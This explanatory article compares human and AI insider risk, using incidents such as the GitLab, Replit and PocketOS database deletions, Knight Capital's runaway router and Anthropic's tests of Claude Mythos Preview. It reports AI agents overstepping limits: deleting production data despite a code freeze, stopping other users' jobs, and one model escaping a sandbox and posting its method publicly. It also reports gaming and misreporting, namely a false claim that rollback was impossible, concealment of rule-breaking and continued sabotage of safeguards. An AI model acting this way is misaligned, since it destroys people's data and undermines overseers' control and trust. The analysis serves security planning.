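# Should an AI system's greater speed and knowledge change the security response when it misbehaves?

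## What is being compared, and how security risk is reckoned

Insider risk is the risk that someone an organisation trusts with access will use it to do harm, on purpose or not. Cashiers, system administrators and contractors have always posed this risk. Companies and government agencies now give similar access to AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text. An agent may hold the same passwords, permissions and duties as an employee while working much faster and drawing on wider technical knowledge. Specialists disagree about whether those differences should change the security response. That response includes everything an organisation does to prevent, notice, stop and repair harm by an actor with access, as well as what happens to the actor afterwards.

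Suppose an engineer and an AI agent both have administrator credentials for a company's customer database, so they have the same access (the systems, data and permissions that a person or an agent may use). On different days, the company tells each of them to delete last month's test accounts and change nothing else. Each finds that a damaged table blocks the work, then deletes and rebuilds the table, and some customer orders disappear. Both break the instruction in the same way, but the agent takes a few seconds, while the engineer takes an hour, during which a colleague might ask what is going on.

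### Misaligned, reckless and mistaken behaviour

The word "insider" can cover both people and AI systems. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) start from a narrower definition, a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They add that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The broader sense is more useful for planning, since a company has to set its controls before anyone has betrayed it. An insider, then, is a person or AI system that could use legitimate access to harm the organisation, with or without malice. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI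 as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum largely from the AI safety group Apollo Research, point out that US government policy already covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly".

The same table can be deleted through misaligned behaviour, reckless behaviour or an honest mistake. In misaligned behaviour, the actor pursues something the developer or operator did not intend, as when an agent deletes the table to conceal its own earlier failure. The human parallel is an engineer who deletes it to get even with a manager, which CISA would class as an intentional threat. In reckless behaviour, the actor pursues the assigned goal but ignores a stated or obvious safety limit, as when it rebuilds the table to clear out the test accounts despite an instruction to change nothing else. CISA's nearest term is negligence, since negligent insiders are generally familiar with the policy and choose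 to ignore it. In an honest mistake, the actor pursues the assigned goal and respects the limits as it understands them, but makes an error such as mistaking the live database for a test copy.

The labels can be hard to apply. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commented in August on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the booking system permitted. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The agency described this as goal misalignment, and more specifically as specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut that meets the stated objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It looks more like recklessness on the definitions above, because the agent was pursuing the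 booking its user had asked for.

A security team often has to act before it can make any such distinction. In all these cases the logs contain a valid login followed by a delete command. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-security vendor SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone or something is using legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether malice, a mistake or a compromised account is behind the action. Booth's company sells products for this problem, but the difficulty is real. Agents add a complication because an outsider or a colleague can manipulate them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical case in which a malicious employee asks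 a software-update agent to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

Working out which of these happened can take days, but the team can suspend the credentials in a minute and usually restore them if the alarm was false. So the first response has to depend mainly on what the actor could still damage. The cause matters later, when the organisation decides what to fix and whether to trust the actor again.

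### Expected harm

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare two actors, since one may have many small accidents and the other a single disaster. The usual starting point is a definition of risk that combines likelihood and damage. NIST's *risk* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes risk as typically a function of the adverse impact an event would have and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST leaves the function open. The simplest choice is to multiply the two, and to split the damage according to whether anyone catches the problem in time:

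expected harm = N × p × [d × h1 + (1 − d) × h2]

N is the number of tasks the actor carries out in a period, and p is the rate of misbehaviour per task, so the expected number of incidents is N × p. The chance of catching an incident within the response window, the period in which stopping the action still helps, is d. The average harm is h1 for an incident caught within that window, including the cost of investigation and repair, and h2 for one that is not.

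Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer does 1,000 tasks a year and misbehaves in one of them, so p is 0.001. Colleagues catch nine incidents in ten. A caught incident costs $1,000 and a missed one $100,000, so the bracket, which is the average cost per incident, comes to $10,900. With one incident a year, that is also the engineer's expected annual harm. The agent is five times more reliable, with p at 0.0002, but it does 20,000 tasks a year and so causes four incidents. It works so fast that overseers catch only six in ten, which raises the average cost per incident to $40,600. Its expected annual harm is $162,400, about fifteen times the engineer's.

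Whether the agent is more dangerous than the engineer depends on what would have happened without it. The agent's expected harm is $8.12 per task, and the engineer's is $10.90. If the company would otherwise have hired twenty engineers to do the same 20,000 tasks, their expected harm would have been $218,000, so the agent is an improvement. If nobody would otherwise have done those tasks, the agent is a large additional risk. People who disagree about whether agents are safer than staff may be using different baselines.

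The same figures can be used to compare ways of reducing the total. Halving the agent's already low rate of misbehaviour would bring it down to $81,200. Automated monitoring that raised d from 0.6 to 0.98 would bring it down to $11,920. A preventive limit is a restriction enforced before an action takes effect, such as a spending cap or a bar on deletion. If such a limit held h2 to $5,000, the total would be $10,400, even with d still at 0.6. The ranking could change with other figures. In general, each percentage point of detection reduces the total by one hundredth of N × p × (h2 − h1), so better detection makes little difference where the damage is complete the moment it starts and h1 is nearly as large as h2.

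### The ordinary controls on trusted people

Organisations had ways of changing these terms long before AI agents existed. Screening, such as checking a candidate's identity, record and work history, is meant to lower p by keeping out people who are likely to misbehave. Least privilege limits h1 and h2 by giving each person only the access their job requires. An engineer without deletion rights cannot delete the table by accident or out of spite. Separation of duties prevents any one person from completing a dangerous operation alone, so whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. Monitoring raises d. Deterrence lowers p by making would-be offenders expect to be caught, so it does little about honest mistakes. Incident response reduces the harm from incidents that still occur by containing the damage and restoring systems.

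These controls are a less solid benchmark than their age suggests. Martin and Mercer, who propose adapting several of them to AI, concede that the evidence for many personnel-security practices is limited. They also warn that organisations underestimate covert insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as proof that it isn't happening. The values of p and d for humans are therefore uncertain too, and so is any claim that agents do better or worse than people.

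### How capability enters the calculation

The capability gap is the difference in speed, knowledge or skill between the actor and those who oversee it. A wider gap does not necessarily mean greater expected harm, because speed, knowledge and the number of copies can each raise or lower every term used to calculate it.

| Term | Speed | Knowledge | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, tasks | Up if the actor fills the saved time with more work; down if one quick operation replaces many small ones | Up if managers hand over more kinds of work; down if fewer attempts fail | Up if each copy takes on new work; down per copy if they share a fixed load |
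| p, misbehaviour per task | Up if haste crowds out checks; down if there is time for extra checks | Up if the actor finds ways round a limit that a novice would miss; down if it makes fewer ignorant errors | Up if copies pass on a bad instruction; down if they check each other |
| d, chance of catching it in time | Down if the action finishes before anyone looks; up if a burst of activity sets off an alarm | Down if the actor can hide its traces; up if it recognises and reports its own error | Down if the volume swamps reviewers; up if repetition makes a fault conspicuous |
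| h1, harm if caught | Up if much happens before the stop; down if repair is quick | Up if the actor reaches valuable systems first; down if it makes a backup first | Up if many systems need repair; down if spare copies keep the service running |
| h2, harm if missed | Up if damage accumulates faster; down if the actor soon corrects it in later work | Up if the damage is well chosen; down if the actor avoids irreversible steps | Up if the fault spreads; down if each copy works in isolation |

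Two sources give some support to the pessimistic entries on d. *Careful adoption* warns that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, so that hallucinations or malicious behaviour go unnoticed. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI insider might be harder to detect than a person because it is faster, can analyse more information, and may have had every known insider case in its training data. They argue from plausibility, as they had very few cases to draw on. They also mention that testers can run an AI model through many automated tests very quickly before anyone relies on it, an advantage that has no human equivalent.

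Twenty engineers who receive an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it in different ways, if at all, whereas twenty copies of one model may all make the same error within the hour. Expected harm is an average, so if the other terms stay the same, it is identical whether the errors coincide or are spread over the year, but the worst day is far worse when they coincide. The correlation is imperfect because agents may take different actions even when their prompts appear identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe.

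### Why access has to be held fixed

People comparing humans with agents can easily confuse capability with access. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to have access to much more information than their human counterparts, because organisations deploy them to process data in bulk. Suppose an agent with rights over a whole finance system does ten times the damage of a clerk who can edit one ledger. If the clerk could have done as much with the agent's permissions, the remedy is to cut those permissions, and the agent's speed and knowledge are irrelevant. A difference in expected harm can be attributed to capability only if both actors start with the same permissions and do the same work under the same oversight.

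Even with the same account, a more skilled actor may get further. Martin and Mercer describe how an AI insider could gain access through impersonation, a cyber attack or persuasion, for example by telling a manager that it cannot finish its task without new permissions. A fair comparison fixes the permissions at the start and counts anything the actor gains by its own skill as an effect of capability. Equal digital permissions also do not mean equal physical access, since the engineer can walk into a server room and remove a disk, and most agents cannot.

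### Three positions

According to the equal-controls position, actors with the same access should face the same controls, whether human or AI, because a delete command does the same damage whoever issues it. Amazon argued along these lines after an interruption to its cloud business in December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. It cited sources who said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, that the fault affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that a manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role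 had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. If its account is correct, a person could have caused the same outage, which bears on h1 and h2. It would still be unclear how often a person would have done so, and whether colleagues would have had longer to step in.

Pistillo and colleagues support equal treatment out of concern about AI, not to defend it. They call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, and want equally rigorous protocols for models whose access is comparable to that of cleared personnel. They add that AI may currently be the greater risk, because insider programmes exist for people and have not yet adapted to models. That difference would be due to the controls rather than to the models' capabilities.

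"Equal" controls can mean the same rules or the same remaining risk. A nightly log review applies the same rule to the engineer and the agent, but by nightfall the agent may have taken thousands of actions and the engineer fifty, so someone who wants equal remaining risk will object. A defender of equal controls could instead propose a review after every hundred commands. That rule is also the same for both, but in practice the agent would be reviewed far more often.

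Others would apply stricter controls to the more capable actor, on the grounds that capability lowers d and raises h2. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, though their longer paper says only that they "might" be. The same principle would justify watching a veteran administrator who knows where the backups are more closely than a trainee with the same password. But knowledge can also lower p. When it does, a blanket rule would put the heaviest restrictions on the actor that errs less often, and might push work towards one that errs more.

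The remaining position is that the controls should differ, with some stricter for the agent and some lighter. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that existing safeguards fit the mistakes that humans commonly make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long. An agent does not get bored, so rotating it would achieve little. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes* (2025) reproduces, they propose research either into models that make more human-like mistakes or into new systems for correcting the mistakes models make now. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly contrasts human insider threats, which depend on motivation and limited attention, with agentic ones, which arise from autonomy. On this view an organisation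 could drop grievance handling for its agents and spend more on automatic limits and rollback. It would need to know which mistakes are typical of each actor, which is difficult because models change faster than people do.

Official guidance does not yet choose between these positions. *Careful adoption* tells organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but also warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers only its use to manipulate or deceive.

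## How far speed matters, from deleted databases to the Knight Capital loss

### An engineer deletes a database at GitLab

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its production database on 31 January 2017 through a mistake by one of its engineers, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The company ran its site from a primary server and kept a live copy of the database on a secondary server in case the primary failed. That evening a surge in load, which GitLab attributed partly to spam, broke the copying process. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary and refill it from the primary, but the refill command kept hanging without a useful error message.

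At about 23:30 UTC one engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way. He meant to wipe the secondary's database directory again but ran the command on the primary. According to an earlier notice from GitLab (2017), he realised this after a second or two and stopped the command. By then only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left. It is hard to imagine an overseer reacting faster.

The backups should have made this a minor incident, but GitLab's daily backup job had been failing because it used an older version of the database software than the server did. The job emailed error messages, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature, so nobody knew. GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed that its other backups were enough. The engineers couldn't recover the data from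 the secondary either, since they had already emptied it. GitLab avoided losing almost 24 hours of data only because an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test.

Copying that snapshot back from slow disks took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about as long. GitLab never recovered the changes users had made since 17:20 UTC. It estimated that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, though the code was stored elsewhere and survived.

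Afterwards GitLab concentrated on making recovery quick and on making it obvious which server an engineer was using, rather than on stopping engineers from running dangerous commands. It reasoned that a safer delete command would protect against one kind of accident but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. It also began taking snapshots every hour instead of every day. If the snapshots work, a deletion can now destroy about an hour of changes, whether a person or a program runs the command.

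### Agents delete databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted his production database. The Stack reproduces his 18 July post about the deletion. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded. He had declared a code freeze, which meant no changes were allowed, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

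This was reckless behaviour on the definitions used here, because the agent ignored a stated limit while working on the app it had been told to build. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an apology claiming it had panicked and destroyed months of work "in seconds", as Fortune (2025) reported. The apology is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any record of the cause. The conditions that allowed the deletion are much clearer. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, and the freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced.

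The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance would explain it equally well. If so, the agent gave the wrong answer because it knew less about the platform than a competent engineer would. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

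PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had a similar experience on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident the next day in a post that TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes in part. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a problem in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It deleted the production database and the attached backups with a single request that took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

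The company's cloud provider, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens that work for a single project. Deletions made on Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel them before then. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and then extended the delay to the programming interface.

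Information Age reported that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent had found the access itself. Both points have some force. The agent did find the token on its own, and an engineer working in staging might not have looked for one. But anyone who opened the same file could have sent the same request, and a token with narrower permissions would have kept that request from harming production.

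### What a slower actor would have changed

The GitLab engineer destroyed nearly 300 gigabytes in a few seconds, and the PocketOS agent did comparable damage in nine. A person can start a destructive command as quickly as an agent can, and the computer runs it equally fast for both. There was almost no time to respond in either case, so slowing the actor down would have achieved little once the command was running.

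The human's mistake also caused the greatest permanent loss of the three. The outcomes depended on what backups happened to exist, so they don't show that human engineers are more dangerous. GitLab lost six hours of changes because its most recent usable snapshot was six hours old. If Railway had not kept separate disaster backups, PocketOS would have fared much worse.

Speed could still matter in the minutes before the command. GitLab's engineers struggled with the copying process for about half an hour, which gave colleagues some time to step in. An agent may go from an error message to a deletion before anyone has read the message. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) similarly argues that agents move faster than people and that "a human hesitates before a bad command". But hesitation helps only if the person knows the command is bad. GitLab's engineer believed he was on the secondary server,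 where deleting the directory was the right thing to do. The half hour didn't help either, because the colleague who could have explained that the refill command normally waits silently was not around.

Abdelwahab also says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse. The GitLab engineer did stop at once, and his team asked for help on the company's chat system. But this difference concerns judgement after an error, and a slow agent could have the same fault.

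Railway's remedy is to delay every deletion by 48 hours. This extends the time to respond from seconds to two days, which is long enough for a person to notice that the database is missing and get it back. The delay works whether an engineer or an agent sent the request, and the provider does not need to know which.

### Amazon's case for equal controls

Amazon argued most forcefully for treating AI and human actors alike after a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which press reports linked to its coding agent Kiro. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the incident user error. According to a copy of the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon also called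 the AI tool's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with such tools.

GitLab's history supports Amazon's general point that manual actions can do this kind of damage. Amazon's argument is weaker on frequency, since an engineer could hold an overly broad role for years without ever choosing to rebuild a live environment to make a change, and Amazon published no rates for engineers or agents. Even if agents do choose such drastic repairs more often, that would be a difference in judgement rather than speed, as there is no sign that a slower deletion would have shortened the outage.

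Amazon afterwards required peer review for every kind of access to production systems. The breadth of the requirement is consistent with Amazon's claim that the tool was not to blame.

Amazon made further changes in March 2026 after a series of outages in its retail business, which is separate from its cloud business. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* relays reports that an outage on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon says that none of the recent incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March that Amazon, in an internal note, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. The Safety Mag described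 this as three months of stricter reviews, additional approvals and automated checks.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and it also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The reports and the denials could both be true if the extra checks depend on how critical the system is and not on whether someone used AI. In that case, Amazon has kept to the equal-controls position while making the controls stricter for everyone.

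### Knight Capital and damage that accumulates

Speed matters much more when harm comes from many small actions than from a single command. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its trading software. The software was far faster than any trader, but it had no superior knowledge and could not work around obstacles, so the case helps separate the effect of speed from the effect of knowledge. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

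Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check. The missed server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new type of order happened to switch on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the function. When trading opened, the server kept sending small orders to exchanges for customer orders that had already been filled.

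The router generated about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning around $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owing around $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them.

People at Knight had chances to catch the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

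Technicians then tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Abdelwahab's description of agents that make things worse while fixing a mistake fits these technicians fairly well. Their error suggests that people can make bad decisions in a fast-moving incident, as well as react too slowly.

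### Calculating the response window

For harm that accumulates, a simple formula shows what speed does:

harm = the smaller of C and r × (t1 + t2)

The harm rate, r, is the damage done per minute. Detection time, t1, runs from the start of the harmful action until someone or something recognises it. Reaction time, t2, runs from then until the action stops. C is a preset cap at which the system automatically halts, whether or not anybody has noticed. Without a cap, the harm is r multiplied by t1 + t2. This formula gives the damage from a single incident, whereas the expected-harm formula in the previous section averages over many.

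Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the firm had stopped the router after five minutes, it would still have lost about $51 million at that rate. An automatic $10 million cap on losses would have halted trading after about 59 seconds.

A person making the same error by hand would have lost far less. Knight lost an average of $115 on each of its 4 million trades. A trader entering one such trade every five seconds, which is fast for a person, would make 540 trades in 45 minutes and lose about $62,000.

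| Time until someone stops it | Trader, by hand | Knight's router, no cap | Knight's router, $10 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $230 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $1,380 | $10.2 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $6,900 | $51 million | $10 million |
| 15 minutes | $20,700 | $153 million | $10 million |
| 45 minutes | $62,100 | $460 million | $10 million |

The same mistake with the same access is thousands of times more expensive at the router's speed. A supervisor could have taken 45 minutes to deal with the trader, but even a one-minute response to the router would have been too late to save $10 million. The cap could apply to both, though the trader would need about five days of nonstop trading to reach it.

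A trader could lose a fortune by typing too many zeros into a single order. As with the deleted databases, the damage is complete as soon as the command goes through, so the actor's speed adds little to it.

The constant rate is a simplification, because the losses probably started more slowly. Only one server was faulty until the technicians spread the problem to the others, so a halt after five minutes might have kept the loss below $51 million. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. A working cap would therefore have to use something the software can measure before it sends an order, such as the size of the position.

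Knight already had a suitable limit of $2 million. Its unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the router in under a second. At the actual loss rate of about 7% of the position, Knight would have lost around $140,000. The limit might also have halted some legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources.

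Better detection would have helped much less. Senior staff noticed the growing position around the market's opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes responding. Even with an instant alarm, they would still have had to work out what was wrong, with no instructions on when to disconnect the router. The 97 emails were a different opportunity because they arrived before trading began, when staff still had time to think.

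### The Market Access Rule

US regulations already required automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to stock exchanges. In the Knight order, the SEC said such controls matter because the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

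The rule requires firms to have controls reasonably designed to stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole past a preset credit or capital threshold, and erroneous orders, such as those that duplicate an earlier order or whose price or size is out of bounds. Firms must also document their controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

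Knight's monitoring screen did not meet this standard. It showed positions after the trades had happened and relied on people to respond, so it could not prevent an order from going out. The SEC also faulted the firm for having no means of halting the router when it behaved abnormally, a point the law firm WilmerHale highlighted for other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

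The SEC responded to fast machines without writing separate rules for machines and people. Its capital threshold covers orders that customers direct and orders that a firm places with its own money, including any that a person types in. The check takes place before each order leaves the firm, so it keeps up with any speed of trading, unlike a requirement for hourly human review.

The rule did not protect Knight. Its compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they were sufficient. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others might also send bad orders.

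### Why a fixed cap suits a fast actor better than an inventive one

A cap could have stopped Knight's router at a set limit, however fast it ran, because the router could do only one kind of damage. Every harmful order went through the same software and added to a position that Knight could count. The router could not open another account or disguise its orders.

An actor that looks for alternatives is harder to contain. For example, an agent that buys computing capacity might have a cap of $10,000 on each purchase. If it needs $50,000 worth, it might place five orders. The company could cap the daily total instead, much as the Market Access Rule applies thresholds in the aggregate. The agent might then charge another department's account, or sign a contract that costs nothing today and $50,000 next month. It could do this without intending any harm if it treats a refusal as one more technical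 problem. The company needs a new limit for each new route, and has to think of the route first.

PocketOS is a modest real example. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions was a sound preventive limit, but it applied only on the dashboard, and the agent sent its request by another route that lacked it. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to avoid the delay or even knew about it. Railway then applied the delay to every route, which is the kind of limit most likely to hold against an inventive actor.

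Caps also fail when they measure the wrong thing. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from copying confidential files, which may cost the company far more than any purchase. Speed can cause a similar but smaller problem if the cap takes time to register what has happened. Knight's position limits for some trading groups didn't include outstanding orders. At the firm's average rate of loss, each second of delay would have cost another $170,000.

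### Human approval as a remedy

Another common safeguard is to have a person approve an agent's actions before they take effect, which works well when there is time. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code at Knight could have averted the whole loss, and the firm had several days to do one. Approval is less useful if the reviewer shares the actor's misunderstanding. If a message had asked the GitLab engineer to confirm that he wanted to delete the directory, he would probably have said yes, because he did want to delete it. A message that named the server might have saved the database.

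Agents create a different problem for approval because they can ask so often. If a developer gets 1,000 requests in a day and spends 30 seconds on each, reading them takes more than eight hours. At three seconds each it takes 50 minutes, but three seconds is hardly enough to understand a command. The developer can either hold the agent to a human pace, which gives up much of the benefit of using it, or approve most requests after a glance, which is known as approval fatigue. Knight's 97 unread emails were notices rather than requests for permission, but they illustrate how people come to ignore messages that rarely call for action.

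The share of requests that people approve can be a misleading measure of the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of the 1,000 requests are harmful and that the developer approves 950. The 50 refusals might include all 10 harmful requests, in which case approval has worked perfectly. But a developer who refused 50 requests at random would have the same 95% approval rate and would, on average, let through 95% of the harmful requests. The approval rate does set an upper limit on how many harmful requests were stopped, since someone who approves 995 requests out of 1,000 cannot have stopped more than five.

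A security team needs to know how often people refuse the requests they ought to refuse. Neither Amazon nor Railway gave a figure for this when describing its incident. A company could measure it by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with real requests and counting how many of the imitations are approved, much as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. Until it has done so, it has little reason to assume that an approval step stops most dangerous requests.

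Approval must also be impossible for the agent to skip. Replit's agent proceeded without Lemkin's permission after he had told it not to. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that did not prevent Amazon's outage either. A person who authorises a change without knowing how much the role allows has not really approved the consequences.

These weaknesses are less serious if requests are rare. Railway's own assistant holds destructive operations for the user to review, and similar schemes could let an agent do everything else freely within automatic limits. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests involve a deletion or another step that is hard to reverse, the developer can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. The automatic limits then have to handle whatever happens too fast for a person to judge, including a long run of small actions that each look harmless.

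## Why Anthropic rated Claude Mythos Preview both better aligned and riskier

Knight's router did its damage through speed alone. An AI agent may also be more skilled than the people overseeing it. The AI developer Anthropic discussed this at length in two documents published on the same day in April 2026. Both concern Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. In the *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin. ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a model tends to do what its developer and users intend.) Anthropic also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

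That rating covers the risk that a model with broad access inside an organisation will act on its own in ways that make a later disaster more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting weaknesses in code. It includes harm that a misaligned action causes as a side effect, but excludes the model's honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. A "very low" rating therefore doesn't mean the model won't delete a customer's database.

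Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave a limited number of partner organisations access for cybersecurity work only, but its own staff used the model widely.

### How often the model took destructive actions

One of Anthropic's tests closely resembles the database accidents at Replit and PocketOS. The model is partway through a difficult task on what looks like a live system but is a simulation, in which another AI model generates the results of each command. It is short of time and has no human to ask, and the easiest way to finish is a destructive action that nobody authorised. The final version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too readily another 0.5% of the time. Both rates were lower than those of Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6,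 Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also tested the models on real internal coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had both models choose what to do next. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often, whichever model the session came from, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which sessions were used. Because both models started from the same point with the same tools, the test comes close to comparing them with equal access. But it measures only how often a model chooses a destructive action, not how much damage the action would cause.

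In everyday internal use, automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, mostly from earlier versions. At that rate, an organisation that generated a million responses a day could still see almost 100 attempts a day.

But some test results were worse than those of earlier models. When outside evaluators started Mythos Preview off with text in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In tests with Andon Labs, an outside evaluation company, early versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue a single goal against competitors.

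### What went wrong in early use

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. This had little to do with skill, since a careless engineer with the same permissions could have done it just as easily.

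Another incident did depend on skill. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox, a secured computer that could reach only a few approved services, and to message the researcher. The model got broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. A less skilled model probably could not have gotten the internet access it needed to do this. Anthropic points out that the model did not reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, the numerical values it would need to run independently.

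In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and then tried to hide it. One came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, then worked on the problem again, reasoning that its final answer shouldn't be suspiciously accurate. Anthropic found no clear case of this behavior in the final version.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goals of their own. Most of the incidents therefore count as reckless behaviour. The concealment is closer to misaligned behaviour, since nobody wanted the model to disguise how it had found an answer.

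### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explained how a better-behaved model could be riskier by comparing it to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. People hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide's skill lets them reach more remote and dangerous places, which can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

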